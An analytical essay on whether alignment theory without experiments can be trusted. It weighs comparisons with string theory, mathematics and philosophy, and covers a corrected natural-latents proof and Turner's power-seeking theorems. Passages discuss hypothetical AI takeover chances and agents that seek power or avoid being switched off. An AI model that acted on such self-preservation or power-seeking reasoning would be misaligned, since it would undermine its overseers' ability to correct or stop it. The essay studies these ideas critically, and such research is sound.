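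Philosophers who rely on intuitions often say that experiments on untrained people don't matter, because experts judge cases better. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* says that this expertise defence was always easy to test and that later studies have confirmed the order effects. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) say its supporters have to show that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and are better. They found philosophers about as likely as others to judge an action differently depending on whether they imagined doing it themselves, although the bias went in the opposite direction.

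Some philosophical judgements seem more stable than this. The 2020 PhilPapers survey also found an order effect in trolley cases. Among philosophers who would not push a man off a footbridge, 84% would turn the trolley if they had read the trolley question first, but only 67% if they had read it second. Bourget and Chalmers then tested nine other pairs of related questions, on subjects such as consciousness and personal identity, and found no significant order effects. Judgements about trolley cases may be unusually unstable. Philosophers who publish an argument have also normally thought about the case for much longer than a minute and heard other people's objections to it.

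### When experience produces expertise

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, examines when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein studied firefighters and other professionals who make good decisions quickly. They expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen, and the expert needs long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn those cues.

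Neonatal intensive care nurses meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but researchers who asked them about particular babies found that they were using signs not yet in the medical literature. Chess masters also meet the conditions, since a bad move usually loses the game. People who forecast political events decades ahead don't meet them, however experienced they are.

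Confidence is a poor guide to which situation an expert is in. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt he could see how well each would do, and he still felt this after the training school's results showed that the assessments were almost worthless.

A philosopher who judges that pushing the hiker is worse than turning the switch never finds out whether that was correct. The only feedback comes from colleagues, who may say that it seems right to them too. This can teach a philosopher which judgements others will accept, but not whether those judgements are correct. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* also treats accurate feedback as necessary for learning from experience. On this account, there was no reason to expect experience with moral dilemmas to make people better at judging them.

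### What philosophers correct well

Philosophers get quick, clear feedback when they check whether a conclusion follows from its premises. If it doesn't, someone can usually give an argument of the same form with true premises and a false conclusion, much as a mathematician gives a counterexample. There is some evidence that philosophers are good at this. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite one study in which philosophers did unusually well on simple mathematical problems with tempting wrong answers, and another in which philosophy graduate students were much better than schoolteachers at evaluating arguments and evidence.

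A dispute that began in the 1980s shows how philosophers can settle a question about an inference. Frank Jackson argued that someone could know every physical fact, and everything that follows from those facts, and still not know what it is like to see red. He concluded that not every fact is physical. Critics accused him of a well-known fallacy. Lois Lane knows that Superman can fly, and Superman is Clark Kent, but it doesn't follow that Lois knows that Clark Kent can fly. In the same way, they said, Jackson's expert might know all about an experience under its physical description and fail to recognise it under another. Stoljar reports that philosophers of mind have conclusively rejected this charge. They still disagree about whether Jackson's argument succeeds.

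Philosophers can sometimes prove that a set of plausible claims is inconsistent. Many people find it natural that the probability of "if the die lands even, it lands six" is just the probability of a six given an even number, which is one in three. In 1976 David Lewis proved that this can't be right in general if such a sentence is an ordinary statement and the rule still holds after one learns new facts. Suppose one learns that the die landed six. The probability of six given even is then 1, so the sentence must have probability 1. If one learns that the die did not land six, the sentence must have probability 0. Before the roll, its probability is the average of these two values, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

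1 × 1/6 + 0 × 5/6 = 1/6.

But by the rule it is 1/3, so one of the assumptions must be given up, though Lewis's proof doesn't show which. Some philosophers deny that "if" sentences are ordinary statements that are true or false, and others deny that they keep the same meaning when the evidence changes.

Philosophers are also good at finding assumptions that nobody had noticed. Until about 1970, most of them assumed that if something could not have been otherwise, people could in principle discover it just by thinking. People needed chemistry to discover that water is H₂O, so philosophers concluded that water might have been something else. Saul Kripke distinguished how people find something out from whether it could have been different. If "water" and "H₂O" are names for the same stuff in every possible situation, water could not have been anything else, even though nobody could have known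 this without chemistry.

Dietrich uses this episode as evidence for his side, because philosophers later revived the view Kripke attacked and both views still have defenders. But the philosophers who revived it had to argue openly for an assumption their predecessors had made without noticing.

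## Four views of what alignment theory resembles

String theorists, mathematicians and philosophers all work mostly without experiments, but some of these groups are much better than others at catching their own mistakes. How far to trust alignment theory therefore depends partly on which of these fields it resembles, and people in alignment disagree about that. Many of them argued about it in August 2025 in the comments under Alex Altair's essay *Agent foundations* on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers publish much of their work. Others continued the argument there in 2026. These exchanges are informal and some participants use pseudonyms, but people with different views answer each other directly.

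Altair thinks agent foundations is neither quite mathematics nor quite science, because it studies agents, which exist in the real world, with almost entirely mathematical methods. He spends his time reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to prove theorems. To him, being asked what experiments he plans to run feels like being asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype.

### The comparison with string theory

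Nate Showell, one of the commenters, thought "not really math, not really science" also described string theory well. Showell's complaint about agent foundations was much the same as Hossenfelder's about physics. In Showell's view, string theorists and agent foundations researchers both chose subjects in which they cannot test their ideas. String theorists chose the smallest distances and the very early universe, and agent foundations researchers chose idealised superintelligent systems.

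Both groups can compare their theories with real things, the first with known particles and forces and the second with humans and today's AI. But Showell thinks they mainly overfit to these, adjusting a theory until it matches the cases everyone already knows. A theory with enough adjustable parts can always be made to match, so a good match is little evidence about new cases. Early computer scientists could at least expect to run experiments one day, but Showell doesn't think agent foundations researchers can.

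Altair replied that Showell had misunderstood the goal. Altair wants a general theory of agency, which would make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Showell answered that idealised superintelligence was the method, not the goal, just as string theorists study extreme energies to learn about ordinary particles. He also asked to see some of the predictions. Altair said that most people in the field don't use that method either.

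Another researcher, Cole Wyeth, did make a prediction, which concerns Solomonoff induction. This is an idealised way of predicting a sequence that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and averages their predictions. No real computer can do this exactly, but Wyeth predicted that language models would be fairly good at continuing sequences produced by random programs, even without training on that task.

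Wyeth tested this in a week-long project with GPT-2, an old family of language models, on 10,000 sequences of zeros and ones. The models easily beat simple statistical methods that predict each digit from the few before it, and nearly matched a network Wyeth had trained specially for the task. But larger versions of GPT-2 were not consistently better, and Wyeth could not tell whether the models were approximating Solomonoff induction or doing something else that happened to work. One reader suspected that even a very crude search through a rich enough set of patterns would give similar results.

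Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, set a stricter test. If a predictor averages over many hypotheses and gives one of them a weight of 0.10, it assigns what actually happened at least a tenth of the probability that this hypothesis did. The predictor can therefore fall behind the hypothesis by at most log₂(1/0.10), or 3.32 bits, however long the sequence is. They used a simple code that tracks how often each digit has appeared as the hypothesis.

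All 26 language models tested fell further behind than that. After 24 digits, the best was 4.5 bits behind the simple code and the median was 36.5 bits behind. Over 256 digits, the three models closest to the limit settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, as an ideal predictor would if it had given the code a weight between 1 in 128 and 1 in 8,192. Other models kept falling further behind. The largest model had 35 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the result may not hold for the best models.

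So Showell was wrong to say that nobody in the field makes predictions about existing systems. But the prediction may not have supported the theory much, because "fairly good" is a loose standard, and the models failed when other researchers set a precise one. Still, such predictions are easier to test than those of string theory, since anyone with a decent computer can do it.

Altair's position is less clear. In *Agent foundations* he says that experiments on existing models can't help him, because the models don't display the phenomenon he is trying to understand. But he also promised Showell testable predictions about current systems, which seems to conflict with this. He explains that he doesn't have a theory yet, so there is nothing to check.

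### Whether so small a field has searched for rivals

If agent foundations is like string theory, its supporters might borrow Dawid's argument that a failed search for alternatives to a theory is evidence for it. Some already make a similar argument. In a 2026 LessWrong discussion, one commenter wrote that agent foundations and related abstract work appear to be the only efforts that could let humans and superintelligence coexist.

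But failing to find a rival is weak evidence that none exists if the searchers had little chance of finding one. Iliad's *Announcing* invited applications for a five-day conference on the mathematics of agency in March 2026, with about 35 places. ILIAD's *Announcing* expected 150 to 200 people at a broader conference on mathematical alignment research that August. Not everyone in a field attends its conferences, but string theorists have worked in far greater numbers for forty years, and critics still doubt that they have looked hard enough. Altair hopes that agent foundations will one day have as many researchers as nuclear physics or cosmology had, which suggests he doesn't think the search has got very far.

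In the worked example about string theory, finding no rivals raises the theory's probability only from 40% to 40.1% if the search would miss existing rivals 99% of the time.

Many of the searchers also started from the same idea of AI, so they will tend to miss the same alternatives. A researcher who surveyed the field in a talk at a university in Tokyo concluded that most of its programmes go back to about 2014, when people imagined powerful AI as an ideal reasoner rather than a neural network trained on text.

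It is also unclear which theory the argument would support. Topics at the March conference included decision theory, causality, logical induction (Garrabrant's work on unproved statements) and bounded optimality (doing as well as possible with limited computing power). Researchers don't agree that any of these is the right starting point for a theory of agents, so any particular account of agency has many rivals. The approach as a whole is said to have no rivals, but hardly anyone has looked for them.

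### The comparison with mathematics and early computer science

Altair prefers to compare his field with computer science. He argues that in ordinary science, people observe something and look for the laws behind it. With AI, they already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the training algorithms, and want to know what will happen. He thinks researchers have enough data about agents but don't yet understand it, much as the axioms settle whether a conjecture is true before anyone finds the proof. Chemists, by contrast, could never have learned what matter is made of from everyday experience.

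Altair accepts that people need some experience of the world to work all this out. Archimedes could not have invented the theory of computation, since nothing in his life would have suggested the idea of a computing machine. But Altair thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have done it without knowing about transistors, if they had believed the world depended on it. He thinks today's researchers also have enough experience, after decades of living among agents.

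Two readers, gjm and dsj, doubted Altair's main historical example. He had written that Alan Turing studied computation so that people could build better computers, and that Turing already had considerable experience with them. As dsj remembered from Andrew Hodges's biography, Turing devised his theory to solve a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert, which was whether a mechanical procedure could decide which statements of logic are provable. The theory became useful to engineers later. Altair replied that he was not very confident of his version and was glad they had questioned it.

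The correction weakens the comparison. Turing had a precise problem that other mathematicians had set, and they could check his answer. Alonzo Church also solved it in 1936, with a definition of computation that looked completely different. Turing showed that the two definitions were equivalent, which is a large part of why people trust them. Agent foundations researchers have no such problem, and Altair says they are still working out which mathematical objects to study.

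An anonymous reader objected to Altair's argument that computation may be unusually easy to formalise. People also have an intuitive idea of consciousness, for example, but nobody has found a neat mathematical definition of it. We hear about the pure mathematics that turned out to be useful and not about the much larger amount that never did. So the reader thinks Altair has assumed that agency will be like computation when he needs to show it.

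The critic supported this with an old argument by Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher. Ngo had argued that astronomers were right to assume that planets follow a simple mathematical rule, but that sociologists who assumed the same about happiness might spend years on elegant equations built on unjustified simplifications. Ngo said in the comments that he had since changed his mind, and now thinks people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics.

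A reader called aysja defended theorizing without experiment by citing successes such as Einstein's thought experiments, information theory, Turing machines and Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal". Aysja added that most experiments also lead nowhere, and nobody takes that as a reason to stop doing them. The critic answered that those ideas succeeded only because scientists then tested them, fixed their flaws and discarded the bad ideas.

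We can mostly accept both views. The list shows where good ideas often come from, while the critic was asking how anyone finds out that they are good. Biologists could be sure of Schrödinger's prediction only after they worked out the structure of DNA. Turing machines are a better example for aysja, because mathematicians accepted them without an experiment.

Altair thought the critic had exaggerated his view. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, and he intends to apply his theory once he has one, but he can't see how running machine-learning software would help him now. He has worked on this for a little over three years and wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more.

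Mateusz Bagiński was initially sceptical but came to think that whiteboards and Lean code might be enough. He pointed out, though, that agents might instead resemble complex systems, where researchers can prove some results but have to observe or simulate much of the behaviour. His example was Kleiber's law, which says that an animal 10,000 times heavier than another uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Biologists had measured this long before Geoffrey West and colleagues explained it mathematically from the way bodies distribute resources. If agents are like that, theorists will need other people's measurements to know what to explain.

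### What a theorem can promise

Mathematicians can say exactly when a result holds, and some recent work on ideal predictors does this. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask how much of the ideal predictor's guarantee survives when a real model only approximates it. They call each possible source of data an environment. Let w be the weight that the ideal predictor gives an environment at the start, and let η (eta) be how far the real model falls short of the ideal in training, measured in bits. Then the model's total prediction error in that environment is at most about

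1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

Suppose η is 0.1. In an environment with a weight of one half, the sum in the brackets is 1 + 0.2. In an environment with a weight of one in a million, it is about 20 + 100,000. Li and Teng also prove that no better proof could remove the second term, because some models this close to the ideal do make errors of that order in rare environments. Averaged over all environments by weight, however, the extra error is only about as large as η.

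A model could therefore do well on almost every test and still predict badly in rare circumstances. Alignment researchers worry about these circumstances because an AI's first real chance to take over is presumably rare in any training data.

*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) extends this to systems that act. An agent that plans with a learned model partly chooses which situations the model has to predict, and it tends to choose those where the model is too optimistic. In the worst cases, the rarity of the environment and the rarity of the actions multiply, so the error can be much larger than either would cause alone.

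These theorems are useful partly because they state their conditions. But the proofs can't show that a real AI meets those conditions. That is a bridging assumption, which somebody still has to justify separately. Suwandi says existing work that treats language models as approximations of Solomonoff induction does not establish the main condition for any model in use.

### The comparison with philosophy

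Carlsmith compares conceptual alignment research with philosophy because people have to judge both by argument. His examples go well beyond agent foundations. They include Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an early case for worrying about alignment; Google DeepMind's plan for making advanced AI safe; and work on how people might elicit a model's knowledge.

If the comparison with philosophy is right, then judging by the surveys of philosophers, alignment researchers may get better at stating their positions for decades without agreeing on which one is true.

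Carlsmith has met researchers who think theory without experiment is the only alignment work that matters and others who think it is irrelevant, and he agrees with neither group. He expects some of it to be necessary for building superintelligence safely, and he doesn't conclude that people should stop doing it. But he is cautiously optimistic that developers could first build an AI that does alignment research as well as the best humans, without needing any major conceptual advance that they can't test.

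One reply is that alignment theory only starts out as philosophy. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued this in 2021 in the comments on *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (adamShimi, 2021). In 2014, MIRI was almost the whole field of alignment. Bensinger said its researchers had tried to sketch how to align a powerful AI and immediately got stuck on puzzles about self-reference and counterfactuals. They wanted to clear up their confusion and get back to the sketch, not to solve philosophy.

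Bensinger's model for this was Judea Pearl's work on causality, which turned the old philosophical question of what it means for one thing to cause another into mathematics that scientists can use. adamShimi agreed that this was a success, but noted that Garrabrant had since questioned some of Pearl's assumptions. He also warned that because a formal model looks much more serious than the fuzzy intuition behind it, people forget that they were trying to understand the intuition.

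Pearl's example shows that a philosophical question can become a mathematical one. But statisticians and epidemiologists could try his methods on real data, an advantage that theories of superintelligent agents don't have.

### A less flattering kind of philosophy

In 2026 a newcomer to alignment research made a harsher comparison. Reading about agent foundations reminded this writer of studying French philosophy at college, and in particular of Jacques Lacan, a psychoanalyst who built on Freud's theory of the unconscious and expressed his ideas in graphs and algebraic symbols. Freud had pushed psychology in a useful direction, and later researchers used experiments to decide which of his claims to keep. Lacan added more theory to Freud's while cognitive science developed elsewhere. The symbols made his work look rigorous, and readers could feel clever for decoding them.

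The newcomer's main example from alignment was Andrew Critch's work on "boundaries". Critch begins with everyday cases, such as whether an employee keeps work separate from private life, and later formalises the idea with Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates a system from its surroundings, so that someone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. The newcomer liked the original idea but worried that the mathematics made it seem more precise than it was. The newcomer also complained that the "epistemic status" labels on many forum posts, which warn readers that a claim is speculative, let authors say whatever they like.

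Several readers objected to the essay. One said that it accused the field of being both too loose and too formal. This reader argued that analytic philosophy would be a better comparison if the trouble is formal work with no connection to reality, and that the essay should not have criticized the formalisms if the trouble is vagueness. Another listed technical researchers, including Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, whose work doesn't fit the description, and added that analytic philosophers often start from thought experiments without stating any axioms either.

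A third reader replied that experiments on superintelligence are impossible for now, and that researchers who stick to what they can test are choosing problems for being easy to study. This reader thought it would be better to spend decades on a problem that matters, even if they mostly fail. The newcomer accepted much of this, and said that the essay was a request for researchers to state their assumptions, not a case against agent foundations as such.

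The comparison with Lacan seems unfair to Critch. With a formal definition of a boundary, a reader can work out whether a particular system has one and object if the answer is silly, which nobody can do with Lacan's algebra. But the definition helps only if somebody tries it on real examples. The request for explicit assumptions is also reasonable, even if the comparison is unfair.

### The comparison with a young experimental science

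The remaining view is that researchers can't test alignment theory yet but will soon be able to test at least part of it. Carlsmith also gives this view some support, observing that researchers can now test hypotheses about deceptive models and about supervising AI that people first discussed when they had no way to test them.

Altair's anonymous critic thought the tests should have started already. Researchers can study human beings, who are intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, and AI models, which anyone can experiment on cheaply. If researchers can't learn anything about either from a theory of agency, the critic saw no reason to trust it about the first really dangerous systems. It would be useful to ask how far today's models behave like agents, since people clearly do in some ways and not in others.

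The researcher who gave the Tokyo talk had a list of similar questions, such as whether ChatGPT uses anything like logical induction and how Gemini updates its beliefs. Theorists had spent years developing mathematics that was supposed to apply to any agent, and impressive AI systems had been available since 2022, yet the researcher had found hardly any attempts to apply the mathematics to these systems. Such attempts would be interesting whether they succeeded or showed theorists why the mathematics doesn't help.

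Defenders of agent foundations reply that such tests could mislead, because a more capable AI might work on quite different principles or even invent a new kind of AI. This possibility is a good reason to be careful about what a test shows, but such a difference would also make a theorist's intuitions less reliable, since those come from living among humans.

### Whether there is a middle position

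Many people would settle for saying that agent foundations is worthwhile but needs more empirical grounding. Fernand0, in *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, a series of posts from 2026, argues that this makes no sense. The argument goes as follows:

1. Either there is a well-defined theory of agency to discover, or there isn't.
2. If there is, it will end up like the theory of computation, as a self-contained network of concepts and proofs. Building computers puts that theory to use but doesn't improve it, so agent foundations wouldn't need empirical grounding either.
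3. If there isn't, the field has no subject of its own, and people should direct their experiments at whatever real questions remain.

The field could lack a subject in several ways. It might be about nothing. It might mix up unrelated questions, like someone in the early 1800s trying to explain "blueness" in gemstones, the sky and German Romantic poetry with a single theory. Or agency might make sense only as part of some larger theory.

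Fernand0 also argues that the middle position is popular because people who disagree about the field can all accept it. If Alice believes in the field and Bob doesn't, they can still agree that it contains some bunk and that experiments could rescue part of it. Alice means that a young field will naturally produce some failures, which other researchers may be able to use, while Bob means that only the experimental part is worth keeping.

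The observation is a good one, but the argument confuses what a finished theory looks like with how people find it. Geometry is now a self-contained body of proofs, but people measured land long before Euclid. The basic theory of natural selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in survival, and can be stated without mentioning animals, but Darwin had to study many animals to arrive at it. A future textbook on agency might likewise contain no experiments even if researchers needed them to find the right definitions.

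Another reader objected that a theory can't solve the problem unless it describes today's examples of it. Fernand0 answered that people might understand some simpler but more powerful agents well enough to protect themselves from complicated ones. He also allowed that researchers could use experiments to decide which parts of the theory are worth pursuing, but he didn't count that as agent foundations. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what belongs to the field, though someone has to do the experiments either way.

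*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, from the same series, is more useful for deciding what to do next. It describes a field where progress never makes the goal feel closer and people fail and give up, though nobody has shown that the goal is out of reach. Kant tried to refute every argument for God's existence at once by showing that there were only three kinds. A similar attempt on agent foundations would either succeed, which would save people a lot of work, or reveal a direction nobody had tried.

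### Different writers, different parts of the field

Some of these people are discussing different subjects. Showell, Altair and Fernand0 are discussing agent foundations, while Carlsmith's category also includes threat models, strategies and safety cases, most of which involve no mathematics. *Agent foundations* says that researchers in other parts of AI safety can usefully experiment on existing models, so Altair could accept everything Carlsmith says about the debate proposal.

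adamShimi tried to sort this out in 2021 by dividing alignment research into conceptual and applied work and arguing that each needs the other. Bensinger wasn't sure where MIRI's own work belonged, since some of it consisted of software experiments on ideas far removed from ordinary machine learning. He suggested asking separately whether research concerns existing kinds of AI or new ones, and whether people do it on whiteboards or in code.

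Each comparison can therefore be right about part of alignment research. Garrabrant's theorems about unproved statements resemble mathematics, the arguments in Bostrom's book resemble philosophy, and AI debate is now studied experimentally. It is a mistake to treat the reliability of one part as a reason to trust another, for example by citing a proof's rigour to defend the definition it starts from.

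### Three points that divide the views

Even after allowing for this, the views disagree about three matters that evidence can bear on.

The comparison with computer science depends on theorems about ideal agents applying to real systems. If the assumptions connecting the two usually hold, or if researchers can check them, the lack of experiments matters much less. If they usually fail, the proofs may be correct but tell us little about any AI people build.

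The views also imply different track records for claims made before they could be tested. If alignment theory is a young experimental science, many of its early claims should have survived later testing, or at least led to good experiments. Showell and the anonymous critic would expect a poor record. Nobody has counted the successes and failures of Dawid's arguments in physics, but there are now enough cases in AI to start such a count.

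The views also differ on whether errors will be found in time. Alignment researchers may not be able to wait as long as mathematicians or philosophers can. Altair would like a few more years to develop a theory he can check. Bensinger said in 2021 that MIRI still believed in its work on agent foundations, but had moved much of its effort elsewhere because there might not be enough time to finish that work.

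## Whether theorems about ideal agents apply to real AI

Altair hopes that people can learn about powerful AI largely by proving theorems, as Turing did about computation. Alignment researchers have run into three problems with such theorems. The proof may contain a mistake. Even if the proof is sound, a formal term such as "power" or "goal" may not capture what people meant by the word. And the bridging assumption, that the AI somebody actually builds meets the theorem's conditions, may be false.

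### A proof that lasted eight weeks

To tell an AI what to care about, or to look inside it for what it believes, we need a way to translate between its concepts and ours. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions that guarantee a translation. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about the same environment but explain them with different hidden variables, or "latents", and ask when one agent's latents must be a function of the other's.

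Suppose two newspapers report the same football match, and the latent is who won. It is a natural latent if it meets two kinds of condition. Under mediation, once you know who won, reading one report tells you nothing more about the other. Under redundancy, either report alone tells you as much about the winner as both together. Real reports also share the score and the weather, and sometimes contain misprints, so the conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

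KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

which is the average cost of predicting with the distribution Q when events really follow P.

They then wanted to adjust an approximate latent so that it meets one redundancy condition exactly. Suppose we replace the real winner with a guess by someone who has read only the second newspaper. If that report makes a home win 90% likely, the reader guesses "home" 90% of the time. The guess depends only on the second report, so one redundancy condition now holds exactly. On 21 August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell claimed in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that the other condition still holds approximately, with an error at most nine times the larger of the two original errors.

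The proof had three steps:

1. Reveal the latent only rarely and show a blank the rest of the time. This shrinks all the errors in proportion, so a bound that holds for tiny errors must hold for large ones.
2. When the errors are tiny, the KL divergence behaves like the square of an ordinary distance.
3. The original and final distributions are at most three short steps apart. If each step has length √ε, the whole path is at most 3√ε long, and squaring that gives 9ε.

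The mistake is in going from step 1 to step 2. The KL divergence behaves like a squared distance when the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1, and shrinking doesn't change the ratio. If P gives an event a probability of 0.2 and Q gives it 0.1, shrinking might turn these into 0.00002 and 0.00001. The difference is tiny, but one is still twice the other, so the approximation is as bad as before.

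Jeremy Gillen had commented early on that the first step felt like magic and made him slightly suspicious. He and Alfred Harwood later worked through the proof as part of a project at Dovetail, Altair's research group. They hoped to improve the bound, but in mid-October they found a case in numerical tests where the error grew more than tenfold. One of them was sure this was a rounding error and spent a full day looking for it in the code. According to the discussion under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar exceptions in their own tests and had also blamed rounding. Gillen and Harwood settled the question by redoing the calculation with exact algebra software.

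Wentworth and Lorell accepted the counterexample within days and found that they could adjust it to make the error grow by any factor, so replacing nine with a bigger number would not fix the theorem. They thought it more than 80% likely that this was a fatal flaw in a large part of their theory.

The flaw mattered because they had started building on the result the day after they published it. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* used it to argue that whenever an approximate natural latent exists, there is another, nearly as good, that can be calculated from the observations without guessing. They had spent most of four months on this problem and had offered a $500 prize for solving it. They expected to base nearly all their later work on natural latents on the answer, but they had to discard it along with the earlier result.

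### Changing the measure

On 31 October Lorell published a repair, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = (P + Q)/2.

Suppose something happens 10% of the time and a forecaster gives it a probability of one in a million. The KL divergence is about 1.5 bits. If the forecaster had said one in a trillion, it would be about 3.5 bits, and it keeps growing as the forecast approaches zero. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.05 bits in both cases, and it never exceeds 1 bit. Its square root is a true distance, so in a proof we can add up the steps of a path without an approximation.

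Lorell proved that if the original redundancy errors are ε₁ and ε₂ and the original mediation error is εₘ, then after resampling one redundancy error is zero, the other is at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)², and the mediation error is at most (2√ε₁ + √εₘ)². If all three original errors are 0.01, no new error can exceed 0.09, so the factor of nine still holds under the new measure. The theorem now also covers mediation.

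The repair is sound, but it leaves open which measure the definition should use. Wentworth and Lorell had used the KL divergence almost everywhere because it has a clear meaning for an agent trying to predict the world. Lorell said that they were not sure whether they could or should switch everything to the new measure, and that they wanted a better reason for choosing a measure than that it makes the proof work.

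Gillen and Harwood meanwhile tried to rescue the larger theorem with the KL divergence. Harwood pointed out that one can always use a copy of one of the reports as the latent, which works well if the reports are nearly the same, or a constant, which works well if they have almost nothing in common. In the families of examples he and Gillen tested, the best latent that involved no guessing never seemed to have more than about twice the error of the best latent overall. This gave them good reason to think the theorem was true, but they still had no proof.

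### What "most goals" means

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that an intelligent machine would try to gain resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. Critics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun thought people who worried about this were assuming machines would be like humans. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to settle part of the dispute with a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), and by 2021 they had a version with fairly weak assumptions about the agent's goal.

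The main theorem has these conditions:

1. The world has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
2. What happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action.
3. Each state has a fixed reward, and the agent chooses its actions perfectly to get the most reward.
4. The agent cares only about its average reward in the very long run.
5. One group of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another group, so that swapping the labels on some states would turn the smaller group into part of the larger one. Neither group overlaps with the remaining outcomes.

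Under these conditions, Turner and colleagues prove that the larger group is the better choice under "most" reward functions. They define "most" by taking any reward function and shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way. The larger group is the better choice under at least as many of the shuffled versions as the smaller group is.

Suppose a robot can go left and be switched off for good, or go right into a hallway that leads to three rooms, any of which it can stay in forever. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these four long-run outcomes in 24 ways. Being switched off gets the highest reward in six of those ways, so the robot should go right in the other 18, or three-quarters of the cases. With 999 rooms, it should go right in 99.9% of cases.

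The proof pairs each reward function that makes being switched off the best outcome with one that swaps the rewards for "off" and the first room, which makes the first room best. This guarantees only that at least half of reward functions don't favour "off". The sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raises that share to three-quarters in an example with four lasting outcomes, and suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

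The formal definition of power is the average of how well an agent could do from a given state, over many possible goals. If V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and γ (gamma) is how much it values each step compared with the one before, then

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of (V(s) − R(s)).

If every reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the robot's power is ½ when it is off, because it can get only that state's reward, which averages ½. In the hallway its power is ¾, the average of the highest of three such rewards. Going right therefore seeks power in this sense, and it is the better choice under most reward functions.

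Seeking power is not always optimal, though. In one small environment in the appendix, the action that leads to more power (¾ versus ⅔) is optimal for only a third of goals, because it is a detour.

Another version of the theorem covers agents that discount the future, but it requires a closer match between the two choices. As *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates it, each choice must lead into a region that the agent will not otherwise reach, and the larger region must contain a copy of everything the agent could do in the smaller one. Turner and colleagues say that this kind of symmetry is hard to satisfy.

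### Why the definition may not fit

There is no known mistake in the proof. The difficulty is in getting from "most reward functions" to "most AIs".

The count depends on how the modeller divides the world into outcomes. Suppose the modeller notices that the robot could be switched off at any of five charging points and treats these as five outcomes, each with its own reward. There are now five ways to be off and three rooms, so going left is best in five-eighths of the cases, even though the robot and the building haven't changed.

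Developers also don't choose reward functions by shuffling. As Turner and colleagues note, they usually try to specify a good one. The paper also warns that trained systems are rarely optimal, that most real tasks hide some information from the agent, and that its results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Under its definition, keeping away from a ghost in Pac-Man counts as seeking power, which is very different from seizing control of a country. Turner and colleagues didn't yet understand when an agent that seeks power in this sense would take it from others.

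One early sceptic argued that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would need unlimited computation. On this view, the theorem describes brute-force search, which differs from intelligence and only looks the same in the limit. Another reader complained that the paper's title gives the impression that it proves a central argument for AI risk, regardless of what its conclusion says.

In 2022 Alexander Turner, the 2019 paper's first author, argued that it is a mistake to treat a reward function as the goal of the system trained on it. During training, reward changes a network by strengthening whatever computations led to it. The trained network may pursue something that was correlated with the reward, or it may have nothing that deserves to be called a goal. Turner has since said that the 2019 paper made this mistake very strongly. When he considered publicising the sequel, he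 worried that it would reinforce a misleading picture of AI as maximising some utility function.

He still likes the mathematics and is proud of the paper. The sequel drops the requirement that the agent be optimal, so it also covers agents that settle for a good enough result. It needs only a decision process that people could redirect towards different outcomes by changing some setting. This is an improvement, but researchers still need to say which settings are likely in practice. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) also questions how much such theorems can support the fear that AI will disempower humanity.

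Turner's theorem answers the objection that only someone who imagines machines as people would expect them to avoid being switched off. It shows that such behaviour can follow from the structure of an environment alone. It is much weaker evidence about how likely a trained system is to behave this way.

### The argument from money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay $1 to swap a fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple and $100. It swaps the apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana, and the banana for an apple, paying $1 each time, and ends up with an apple and $97. After 33 rounds of this, it has an apple and $1.

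Philosophers call this a money pump. The agent has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy was better in some way and worse in none. It could have refused every swap and kept its $100.

Many writers on AI risk, including Yudkowsky, argue from examples like this that a very capable AI would come to behave as if it were maximising expected utility, because it would not keep throwing away things it wants. Maximising expected utility means giving every outcome a number and choosing the action with the highest average. Such an agent ranks all outcomes, including being switched off and continuing to run, and for most goals it would rather continue. These writers often say that "coherence theorems" support their argument.

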